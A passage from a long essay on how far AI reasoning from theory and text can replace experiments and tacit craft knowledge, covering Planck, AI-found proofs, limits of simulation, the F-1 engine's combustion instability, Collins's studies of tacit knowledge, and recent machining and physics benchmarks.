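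Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. In their account, he was responding to a mathematical failure in the older theory, which implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy. He did not imagine any bodily experience, and they claim that he had no data pointing to packets.

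In October 1900, Planck adjusted an existing formula until it fitted new measurements of heat radiation by Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum. Over the following weeks, he looked for a reason why the formula worked, and that search led him to the idea of packets of energy. A modern program that fits formulas to data could probably have done the first step. The second step was the leap, but Planck already had the right formula when he made it.

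Balani and Panda think that, apart from a body, language models lack a penalty for being wrong that would force them to give up a bad rule. They cite results in which models were no less certain of their answers as questions about causes became harder, even though their accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent. Zhang's models similarly missed their own errors. But a model does not have to face the penalty itself if a laboratory or proof checker rejects its mistakes.

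Zahavy's case rests on one historical example and an argument about how language models work, with no new experiment. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) begins to test it. The paper divides the leap into four steps and examines the first two, in which a model must replace its usual answer with a correct one when the stated conditions rule the usual one out. Several of the 14 models tested could do this. This is a much smaller achievement than proposing a new theory of gravity, but a model tied to familiar patterns would have failed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats Zahavy's limit as unsettled, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system generated.

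### What a mathematical proof can settle

Since Zahavy's paper came out in January, AI has proved far more than he could cite. According to Zhang, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture and solved a Millennium Prize problem.

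These results suggest that language models can do more than rearrange what they have read. OpenAI's model had to invent something, because it had no rule for building its arrangement of points and mathematicians had failed to find such an arrangement for 80 years. However, Erdős had already stated exactly what would count as a counterexample, and people could check the answer without measuring anything.

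Physics differs on both points. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true of the world. In Euclid's geometry, for example, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed other geometries in which there are many such lines or none, and showed that these are as free from contradiction as Euclid's. They could not prove which geometry describes the space around the Sun.

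Starlight passing near the Sun can help distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory of gravity. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Treating light as particles that fall under Newton's gravity gives half as much, and Einstein predicted roughly this smaller amount in 1911, before he had the idea of curved space. An AI could derive both numbers in a moment, but to find out which is right, it would need photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse, or an older observation that depends on the same difference, such as that of Mercury's orbit.

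Proof can reveal more when accepted laws contradict each other. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell noticed that the known laws of electricity and magnetism were inconsistent, and he added a term to reconcile them. The new equations implied that electromagnetic waves exist and travel at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in 1888. An AI that is very good at finding contradictions could plausibly make discoveries like Maxwell's with little new data.

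Physicists already have a contradiction of this kind to work on. General relativity and quantum theory give incompatible accounts of gravity at extremely small distances, and physicists have known this for most of a century. They have proposed several solutions, including string theory, but these typically differ most clearly at around 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the most powerful collider reaches only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. A perfect mathematician could eliminate every proposal that contradicts itself or existing measurements. If more than one survived, choosing between them would require an experiment that nobody yet knows how to build, or a cleverer one that could detect the difference at a larger scale.

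## How far calculation can stand in for testing

Building furnaces, aeroplanes and rocket engines rarely requires undiscovered laws. Physicists have known the laws that govern hot iron, moving air and burning kerosene for about a century, and a theory-only model would know them too. But an equation only states a condition that the answer must meet, and someone still has to solve it. Many of the laws engineers use are differential equations, which relate quantities to the rates at which they change. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes such equations as "easy to write down and hard to solve".

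For one planet circling one sun, Newton's laws lead to a simple formula. For three bodies there is generally no usable formula, so a computer moves each body a little way, recalculates the forces and repeats. This takes very little computing for three bodies, but simulating a lump of iron or a furnace can take so much that it is more practical to build the thing and watch it.

### Exact answers that nobody can afford

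The computing required grows fastest in quantum theory. Some particles have only two levels, such as electrons fixed in place whose spins can point up or down. For a group of these particles, the theory assigns a number to every combination of levels. Two particles have four combinations, three have eight, and 50 have 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At 16 bytes per number, storing the exact state of 50 particles takes about 18 petabytes, and each extra particle doubles that. The state of 300 particles would contain more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Twelve iron atoms contain 312 electrons, and those electrons also move around.

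Storing an arbitrary state takes this many numbers. States that occur in real materials are often more regular, and physicists can describe some of them with far fewer.

Simulating turbulent air takes a lot of computation for a different reason: large eddies break up into smaller ones. How small the eddies get relative to the flow depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L its width and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The smallest eddies are roughly L/Re^(3/4) across, so a simulation that resolves them needs about Re^(3/4) grid points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in three dimensions.

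If the villagers' bellows blow air at 10 metres a second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide, the Reynolds number is about 67,000 and the grid needs some 70 billion points. If they pump twice as fast, the grid needs nearly five times as many points. The time steps must also be shorter, so the total work, which grows roughly as Re³, increases about eightfold. A large computer could still simulate this flow. One of the biggest turbulence simulations so far, on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, used about 35 trillion points.

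More computing doesn't always help, however. The critic who raised the unfamiliar pinball table in reply to *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* was citing an essay by the research group AI Impacts on why nobody can predict a game of pinball. Suppose the ball bounces between round bumpers of radius R and travels a distance D between bounces. If the ball is off course by a small distance δ, it hits the curved bumper where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of δ/R. It then leaves in a direction that is wrong by 2δ/R, and by the next bumper its error has grown to about

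δ × (1 + 2D/R).

If D is twice R, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, almost the width of the ball.

Engineers seldom need to know the path of one ball, though. They can often calculate averages, such as how long a ball usually stays in play. They can also choose designs in which errors shrink, just as a ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts.

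The same critic points out that simulating every electron in a large system exactly would take more resources than building the system. Chemists and physicists therefore almost never attempt such simulations.

### Good approximations and their errors

The most common approximation for materials is density functional theory, which works with the electron density, meaning how much of the electron cloud lies at each point in space, instead of the full quantum state. An iron atom has 26 electrons, so its quantum state depends on 78 coordinates. With only ten grid points for each coordinate, a table of the state would have 10⁷⁸ entries. The density depends on three coordinates, so its table would need only 1,000 entries.

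In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density alone determines the lowest energy the electrons can have. A year later, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned this into a practical method, which splits the energy into four parts:

E = T + V + H + X.

T is the energy of motion the electrons would have if they did not affect one another, V is the energy from their attraction to the nuclei, and H is the energy from the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. X covers everything else. In the usual versions, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the work by about eight instead of squaring it.

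Nobody knows an exact and usable formula for X, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation treats each point as part of a uniform cloud of electrons. It works surprisingly well for many solids, but it predicts that cold iron is non-magnetic and has closely packed atoms, while real iron is magnetic and has a more open arrangement. A later approximation, which also accounts for how quickly the electron density changes, gives the right answer, and physicists knew to trust it over the first because they had already observed real iron.

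Band gaps are another well-known weakness of the theory. A solid's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely, and it determines whether the solid can work as a transistor or a solar cell. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, but common versions of the theory give roughly half that. Versions that need more computation come much closer. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, titotal uses band gaps to argue that the limits of computational science would also hold back a superintelligence.

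Small errors in energy can matter a great deal in chemistry. The rate of a reaction is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. At room temperature, an error of 4 kilojoules per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 20 changes it more than 3,000-fold. At 1,500 kelvin, the larger error changes the rate only about fivefold, so it would matter less to the smiths than to a maker of medicines.

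Better approximations don't always need new measurements. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a neural network that approximates the exchange-correlation functional, the part of density functional theory whose exact form is unknown. Skala learned mostly from much slower calculations on small molecules, and its typical error for the energy needed to split such molecules into atoms was about 4 kilojoules per mole. A theory-only model with enough computing power could do the same by solving small cases almost exactly and using the answers to improve a faster method. It would remain uncertain whether the faster method still worked for a large, messy solid until somebody checked.

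In 2023, Google DeepMind searched for new materials using density functional theory and GNoME, a system trained on earlier calculations. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystals and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

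"Stable" here means that the atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known crystals. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't show how to make the crystal or what it is good for. The test can also reject valuable materials. Diamond would fail it because graphite has a lower energy. So would the iron carbide that hardens steel, which tends to turn, very slowly, into iron and graphite.

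### What the Navier–Stokes proof changes

The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved this autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to calculate the flow of air and water. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof by the company's system that it need not. In the proof, a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. According to Scientific American, the method depends on this outside force, whereas many experts had imagined the problem without one.

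The proof doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate turbulence. It shows that one very special flow exists but gives no formula for the air in a pipe or over a wing. Those flows contain the same range of eddies as before, so a full simulation still needs about Re^(9/4) points. A proof that flows always stay smooth wouldn't have changed that number either, because a smooth flow can have extremely small eddies.

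Real air can't reach infinite speed either. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, so they stop applying once a vortex shrinks to about the distance a molecule travels between collisions, some 70 nanometres in air at sea level. The prize problem also assumes constant density, whereas the gas in a rocket engine expands greatly as it burns.

For *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* (2026), the journalist Adam Kovac asked several specialists in fluids what would change. Florian Schaefer of New York University said engineers already treat the equations as an approximation and care only whether it is good enough. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company specialising in turbulence, hopes the work will eventually lead to better simulations. He estimates a new aeroplane can take ten years and 30 billion dollars, about half of it for building and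 testing physical prototypes, which he blames on poor software.

If Beroz is right, perfect simulation would still leave five years and $15 billion of other work. He has a business interest in finding the existing software inadequate, and he goes too far in saying that engineers always work out lift and drag by experiment. Aircraft makers use simulation to reject many shapes before they build a model for the wind tunnel.

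### Where calculation has replaced experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In principle, a computer can calculate that shape by following the atoms as the chain folds. But it has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so a fold that takes a thousandth of a second needs a trillion steps. In 2011, scientists at D. E. Shaw Research reported that they had simulated the folding of 12 small proteins this way, on a supercomputer built for the purpose. The largest had 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred.

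AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. In a 2020 competition, the second version predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures in a public archive that biologists began in 1971. At the often-quoted cost of $100,000 a structure, the archive would cost about $17 billion to replace. AlphaFold also compares the same protein across many species. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape.

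This supports Ruthenis's point about existing data, but a model trained only on theory could not have reproduced AlphaFold, which depends on structures and gene sequences that people had to measure. AlphaFold also works less well for proteins with few known relatives.

Computers have helped to design metals too. Around 2000, the American company QuesTek set out to design a stainless steel for aircraft landing gear. Its engineers used databases of measured properties to calculate which crystals would form at each composition and temperature, and they needed only a handful of trial alloys. The steel, Ferrium S53, first flew on a military jet at the end of 2010. Making full-sized batches and testing them for strength, fatigue and rust took much of the decade.

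Some of that testing is hard to replace with calculation, because it measures how much the metal varies between batches. For the most critical parts, American aircraft designers use a strength that at least 99 per cent of the metal exceeds, with 95 per cent confidence. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 samples, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05, and a better alloy would need just as many. Engineers who know the pattern of variation need fewer.

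Language models have designed rockets, so far mostly in simulators. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) introduced RocketBench, in which a model chooses a commercial motor and sets the size, materials, fins and parachutes of a rocket like those university teams fly. The two tasks are to reach a target height and to land on a spot about 5.7 kilometres away. After each attempt, the model receives the results of a simulated flight.

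The general-purpose models produced good first designs but were worse than a person at improving them. On the height task, Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.7 points out of 100 when given up to 30 attempts, while the person reached 76.6 in about five. On the landing task, the person scored 91.6 and the best model 71.8. Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The model proposed designs, the simulator scored them, and training made the model more likely to propose designs like the higher-scoring ones. The small model beat both the larger models and the person, and its best rockets landed within 12 metres of the target.

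The model was compared with only one person, who had several years' experience of university competitions, though the paper calls the result a victory over human experts. The 12-metre figure also comes from the simulator and is a less reliable guide to results in a real field. In earlier test flights, the simulator had predicted peak heights to within about 2 per cent, which is some 60 metres on a flight to 10,000 feet. The model was given the wind conditions in advance. The thrust of each motor came from its manufacturer's data, so the model did not have to calculate how the fuel burns, which is one of the hardest things to calculate about a rocket.

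The result does show how quickly a model can improve when software can grade its work. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 101 design tasks from nine branches of engineering and graded the designs mostly by simulation. The best model passed about 34 per cent, and none passed any of the analogue chip tasks. Those models are long out of date, and developers could train newer ones on such tasks the way Simonds did, but this kind of training can teach a model only what the simulator gets right.

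In 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine designed by its program Noyron. Noyron, which is not a language model, combines physical formulas with rules that engineers have written about cooling, strength and manufacturing. The engine, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and was printed in copper by a supplier, worked at its first firing. This is close to the first-attempt success that Ruthenis expects. But engineers had learned many of the rules from earlier engines, and this one produced only about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, compared with about 6,770 for each of the five engines that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket.

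### The engine that shook itself apart

Those large engines, called F-1s, burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The kerosene and oxygen entered the combustion chamber through an injector, a metal plate about a metre across with thousands of holes. Jets from neighbouring holes collided and broke into droplets, which evaporated and burned.

If the pressure rises briefly on one side of such a chamber, the droplets there may burn faster. The extra heat raises the pressure further, and a small disturbance can grow into a wave that races round the chamber. Engineers call this combustion instability. Oefelein and Yang (1993) report in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that the pressure swings were about one and a half times the normal chamber pressure in one early design and about four times in another. Sonny Morea, who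 managed the engine programme, recalls in NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* that the wave could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

The approximate frequency of a sound wave in the combustion chamber was easy to calculate. A wave spinning round a closed cylinder of width W has a frequency of about 0.59c/W, where c is the speed of sound. For hot exhaust gas in a chamber a metre wide, that gives roughly 700 cycles a second. The frequencies measured in tests were lower, between 440 and 540, probably in part because the gas near the injector is cooler and full of droplets. It was difficult to calculate whether the burning would sustain the wave or let it die away, which depended on how the droplets formed, moved and evaporated.

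In 20 of 44 tests of full-sized injectors between January 1959 and May 1960, instability began without any outside trigger. Newer injectors seemed to have solved the problem until 28 June 1962, when an engine destroyed itself on the test stand. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), an online edition of its history of the rocket, reports that NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, then brought in specialists from universities, industry and the Air Force. It also quotes the rocket's chief designer, Wernher von Braun, who wrote in November that engineers had no good rules for designing a stable injector and had to take "almost a completely empirical approach". A solution for one engine usually did not work for another, and scaling up the injector of a smaller engine, the H-1, had already failed.

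Two more engines were lost in the following months, and a senior official asked whether NASA should start work on a backup.

One obstacle was that instability could be rare, so a long series of stable tests proved little. A version of the injector that Rocketdyne had ready by January 1965 ran for a total of 38,798 seconds without becoming unstable by itself, about as long as 52 launches with five engines each burning for 150 seconds. But even if each launch had a 5.6 per cent chance of instability, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of 52 stable launches in a row.

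The engineers therefore set off small bombs inside the running engine. Each held less than a gram of explosive but could briefly double the pressure. If the engine recovered quickly, it would probably survive any smaller disturbance that arose naturally. In early tests, instability could last more than 1,600 milliseconds. By the end, the engineers required the engine to recover within 45 milliseconds.

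They succeeded through many small changes. Wider fuel holes slowed the jets and made larger droplets, which burned further from the injector, where the wave had less effect on them. Copper walls called baffles divided the face of the injector into 13 compartments. No injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb. In one series of tests, tilting the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from them cut the recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Most of these changes had drawbacks. For example, the first wider holes made the engine less efficient and caused a new, slower type of pressure surge.

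Theory helped the engineers choose what to try. Researchers at Princeton had used small engines to show why burning close to the injector was dangerous, and others filmed jets through the transparent walls of a flat model chamber. Computer models were less useful. In late 1964, according to Rocketdyne's *F-1 Combustion Stability Program Report*, a program for calculating how propellant spread through the injector did not match measurements on a test bench. Another model suggested that the surges would stop if the oxygen lost 380 pounds per square inch of pressure on its way into the chamber. The engineers modified an injector and raised the loss to 350, but the surges continued. Because the loss was still below 380, the test did not show whether the model was wrong.

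Oefelein and Yang count about 3,200 full-scale tests during the engine's development, about 2,000 of them in the special programme that ran from October 1962 to September 1966. That programme covered 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles. About 1,300 of its tests used one pattern with one arrangement, while the engineers adjusted details such as the size and angle of the holes. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* also gives figures of 2,000 tests and 210 injector designs.

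Between 1967 and 1973, 65 of these engines launched 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability. Yet a Rocketdyne manager said in 1967 that engineers still did not completely understand what caused the instability.

### Whether today's computers would have spared the tests

A full simulation of the F-1 is still not feasible. Its gas moved at around 600 metres a second, which gives a Reynolds number of roughly 30 million. The grid would therefore need about 7 × 10¹⁶ points, some 2,000 times as many as in the Frontier simulation, even without modelling droplets or chemical reactions.

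Engineers instead use large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large eddies and estimates the effects of the small ones. Researchers have used it to reproduce both steady and unstable burning in a small test engine with 42 injectors. But according to *Large Eddy Simulation of Self-Excited Combustion Instability* (2021), following the vibration until it settles into a regular pattern can take excessive computing time, even for a small laboratory engine.

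Full-sized engines are harder to simulate. Engineers at JAXA, the Japanese space agency, write in *Large-eddy simulation of a full-scale liquid rocket engine combustor* (2022) that instabilities often first appear in full-scale tests and are difficult to predict. They had stopped their previous full-scale simulation because the calculation itself became unstable. The method has continued to improve. *Flamelet-based Modeling of High-Pressure Cryogenic Methane/Oxygen Flames* (Schintu, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as a rapidly emerging tool for designing injectors. It adds that engineers have only limited measurements to check simulations against, because conditions inside the engine are so extreme.

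Modern simulation could therefore probably have replaced many of the tests that compared holes and baffles, especially once engineers had adjusted it to match the first few dozen firings. It would not have replaced all of them, because a simulation that correctly ranked ten injectors could still fail to predict whether the best one would recover from a bomb in 40 milliseconds or 400, and astronauts' lives depended on the difference.

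An AI could also have suggested an engine that needed less calculation. Waves in a narrow chamber have a higher frequency, and burning droplets often respond too slowly to sustain them. Soviet engineers in the 1950s also struggled with instability in large chambers, so they built an engine with four smaller chambers and a single set of pumps. Five engines of this type launched the first satellite in 1957.

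## How much practical knowledge is written down, and whether models have it

People who build things know a great deal that isn't in the drawings. NASA still had the drawings of its F-1 rocket engine, despite a popular story that it lost them, when young engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center studied the engine around 2012. They found that the drawings did not fully describe it, because workers in the 1960s had built each engine largely by hand and made small adjustments that nobody wrote down. The engineers took an old engine apart and scanned the pieces, and in January 2013 they fired its gas generator, the small burner that drives the pumps.

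An AI that had read every surviving document about the F-1 would have started with the same gaps. Whether it could fill them depends on why the knowledge was missing.

### Why know-how stays unwritten

Since the early 1970s, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied how scientists pass on their skills. Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, but Collins complains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that Polanyi made this more mysterious than it is. Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge that feel alike to a learner and usually occur together.

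Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but its owner may be keeping it secret or may not realise that the learner needs it. For example, a smith who has always stored her charcoal under a roof may not think to mention it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is the knowledge in bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks it is hard for people to put into words because of how human bodies happen to work, and gives the example of cycling on the Moon. If a rider's weight sits at a height h above the ground, a small lean grows about 2.7-fold in a time of √(h/g). With h at one metre, this takes about 0.3 seconds on Earth and 0.8 seconds on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. On a small enough asteroid, a cyclist would have time to work out each turn of the handlebars from Polanyi's formula.

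Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in that community. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but it could not judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what the people who eat the bread expect.

Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he cannot foresee how anyone would do this for collective knowledge. He allows that some genius may find a way. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, which doesn't require any knowledge held by the group. If Turner is right, an AI might learn what Collins calls collective knowledge as a newcomer does, through enough conversation and correction.

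### A laser and a crystal

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed several British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which Canadian researchers had announced in 1970. None succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had talked to somebody who had already built one, and advice from people who had only heard how to do it was not enough. Even a learner with a well-informed and willing teacher usually needed extended contact with them.

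In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that some lasers built from articles would not work because the wire from a capacitor was too long. A TEA laser needs a very fast pulse of current, because the gas tends to break down into sparks during a slower one. The time the current takes to build up is proportional to √(LC), where C is the capacitance and L is the inductance, which is roughly proportional to the wire's length. If the wire supplies most of the inductance, doubling its length makes the current take about 40 per cent longer to build up.

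A circuit diagram doesn't give this length, since it shows only which parts connect to which. An AI that knew the laws of electricity could have spotted the fault from a photograph of the apparatus, but not from the diagram. Collins now regards much of what the laser builders knew as relational. Somebody could have told the newcomers about the wire if anyone had known to mention it.

His study of sapphire shows how long this kind of gap can last. Physicists who hoped to detect gravitational waves wanted materials that ring for a long time after being struck. They measure this with the quality factor, Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. A crystal that rings at 50,000 cycles a second with a Q of 100 million takes over ten minutes to fade that far.

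Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that after a group at Moscow State University reported extremely high quality factors (Q) for sapphire, nobody in the West repeated the measurements for about twenty years. Part of the difficulty was supporting the crystal without drawing energy out of it. The Moscow physicists hung it from a fine thread with a trace of grease, which one of them applied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. Physicists at Glasgow University succeeded in the summer of 1999, after the two groups had spent time in each other's laboratories.

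The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists a reason to keep trying. Until they trusted the Moscow group, they could not tell whether they were failing because they lacked the skill or because the published figure was wrong. Collins suggested that scientists should report how difficult a measurement was as well as its result. An AI advising on an experiment would face the same uncertainty about a published recipe. After ten failed attempts by people it could not watch, it would still have to guess whether to change the recipe or ask them to try again.

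### Knowledge that nobody knew they had

American weapons makers had a similar problem with their own product. In the 2000s, the US government wanted to refurbish old nuclear warheads that contain a material code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible could no longer make it. The agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. Making it again took years and cost an extra $69 million.

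Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern cleaning removed. The retired workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them would not have been enough. The smith, by contrast, could have explained how she kept her charcoal dry if someone had asked. To find the impurity, scientists had to compare the old material with the new. An AI could have suggested that comparison, perhaps much sooner, but somebody would still have had to carry it out.

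It is hard to judge how often such hidden causes matter, because people notice them only when a process stops working. Collins's laser builders probably passed some on without knowing it, since a visitor who copies a whole apparatus also copies the parts that nobody has realised are important.

### What three physicists could do with a library

The best historical evidence for learning from documents comes from the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. A third physicist later replaced one of them. The physicists built nothing. When they wanted a test result, they described the test in writing, and specialists at the laboratory sent back an estimate. The exercise ended in 1967, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

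Three decades later, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. American designers told them that the craft takes years to learn and relies on judgement where calculation is incomplete. If governments stopped designing and testing weapons, and the designers retired without training successors, the bomb might be partly "uninvented": a later programme could still succeed, but it would have to relearn much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain took longer than the United States to build a first bomb, even though both had inside information about the American project.

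That comparison is weaker than it looks, because countries spend much of the time producing the material and building factories. Those delays have little to do with whether designers can learn from documents.

The Livermore exercise shows that capable people could fill the gaps in the open literature well enough to satisfy experts. It doesn't count against MacKenzie and Spinardi's claims about manufacturing, because the physicists manufactured nothing. Unlike a reader alone in a library, they had practised physics for years under supervision, and the specialists' estimates gave them some of the experience that a real programme gets from its tests. A text-trained model working alone has no such specialists to consult. The three physicists also knew from the start that the task was possible, as the Glasgow physicists did after their visit to Moscow.

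### A small brass part

Machining is a more ordinary test of how much craft knowledge language models have picked up. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, while a milling machine holds the metal still and spins the tool. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine parts for rocket engines, asked leading models to plan how to make a long, thin brass part that most machinists would consider routine. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) reports the results.

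Most of the models could not even describe the part correctly. They missed flat surfaces and described holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans would have failed in the workshop. It proposed clamping the part at one end, machining some features and then turning the whole clamp to drill a hole at that same end, which the clamp would have blocked. Its plans also didn't account for the risk that the thin part would bend or vibrate against the tool. When Karvonen raised the problem, it suggested a standard support that would probably have made the part bow.

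Karvonen's own solution goes against the usual textbook advice to take several light cuts. Machinists can start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut to the final diameter in a single deep pass. Physics explains why this works. A bar of length L and diameter d, clamped at one end, bends under a sideways force F by

64FL³/(3πEd⁴),

where E is the stiffness of the metal. A bar four times as thick is therefore 256 times as stiff. As the tool moves towards the clamp, the thick, uncut part of the bar supports the point where it is cutting.

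A theory-only model could derive the formula, and a text-trained model has certainly read it. But Gemini could not have learned from the formula or the textbook that the usual advice fails for this part. Karvonen learned the trick from mentors and thinks such details go unrecorded because writing them all down would take too long. Publishing the trick turned this relational knowledge into text, so a newer model that solves the same problem might have read the answer.

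Later models make fewer of these mistakes. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer, describes a weekend spent testing models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on two lathe tasks. Each plan had to pass about 30 to 50 checks. One of the available metal bars was long enough for the part but left only 5 millimetres to hold it by, and every model avoided choosing it. The models usually got the order of operations right, but they sometimes failed to support the far end of the part or leave enough room to cut it off cleanly. No model produced a workable plan for the harder part.

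Occasional mistakes matter here because a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, as with the rocket's thousand choices. Asking the models to check their own work did not raise their scores.

*MillBill* (2026), which has the newest results, tested AI systems on 100 parts in a simulated milling machine. GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code for the cutting paths, left an average of 94.3 per cent of each part's surface within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0 per cent. The MillBill system, in which conventional software calculates the paths and a small language model revises the plan, reached 97.4 per cent. It still reached 97.0 per cent without the language model.

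So for these parts, standard practice written out as rules was nearly enough. That is good news for an AI that relies on records, but the test left out most of what Karvonen's brass part needed. The simulator did not check whether anyone could clamp the part, and it ignored bending, vibration and tool wear. Getting 94.3 per cent of the surface right also does not mean that 94.3 per cent of the parts would be usable, because a bearing seat that is slightly too large can make an otherwise perfect part useless. The general-purpose models also had no feedback on their programs, while MillBill could simulate a plan and revise it up to twice.

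Machine shops hold more evidence than models have been able to learn from. Andy suspects that old hard drives around the world contain drawings of parts alongside the programs machinists used to make them. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assembled a small collection of this kind, with 800 real, expert-reviewed machining records, but used all of them for testing and trained its system on about 50,000 artificial examples. If manufacturers shared real records on a large scale, models could learn much that is now relational knowledge, though a program that worked doesn't usually show which alternatives the machinist rejected, or why.

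Some of what machinists know is never recorded. A fingertip can feel a step of about 25 micrometres, which ordinary video would not show. AI-controlled robots struggle with work that depends on touch. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), roughly 80 per cent of the leading models' failures on simulated tasks came after the robot had successfully touched the object. In one failure, a lid was 6 millimetres off centre but looked almost the same on camera as a properly placed one. In a button-pressing task, three of the four models pushed the button past the end of its travel because they could not feel the force.

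The models can often correct larger mistakes. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that they recovered from most failed grasps and incomplete movements. They recovered from only a third of the failures in which the robot reached its target but then lined something up badly or did not get the intended effect. More attempts did not help. Force sensors might help, since part of the problem is missing information.

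### Textbook answers and laboratory answers

Models now have little trouble with written physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models were close to the top score on leading physics tests once physicists had checked the answers by hand. Objecting to a flawed task is a separate skill. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 valid problems about beams, but in one version of the test it rejected only 8 of 20 problems whose targets exceeded a known limit. It missed two of the five that exceeded the limit by 30 per cent. It rejected 19 of the 20 when the question stated the limit, and got all 20 right when asked only whether each task was possible.

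Opus 5 therefore had the knowledge it needed but did not always use it unprompted. An experienced engineer given an impossible specification would be expected to say so. This failure looks easier to fix than a gap in the written record, because better training or a routine second question might be enough.

The gap is wider in chemistry. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 13 models 800 questions about the properties of molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 96.4 per cent, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions it declined. The researchers, who work for a company with an automated chemistry laboratory, then asked most of the same models about unpublished results from that laboratory. The models saw the ingredients and conditions of 640 reactions, half of them successful, and had to predict which had succeeded.

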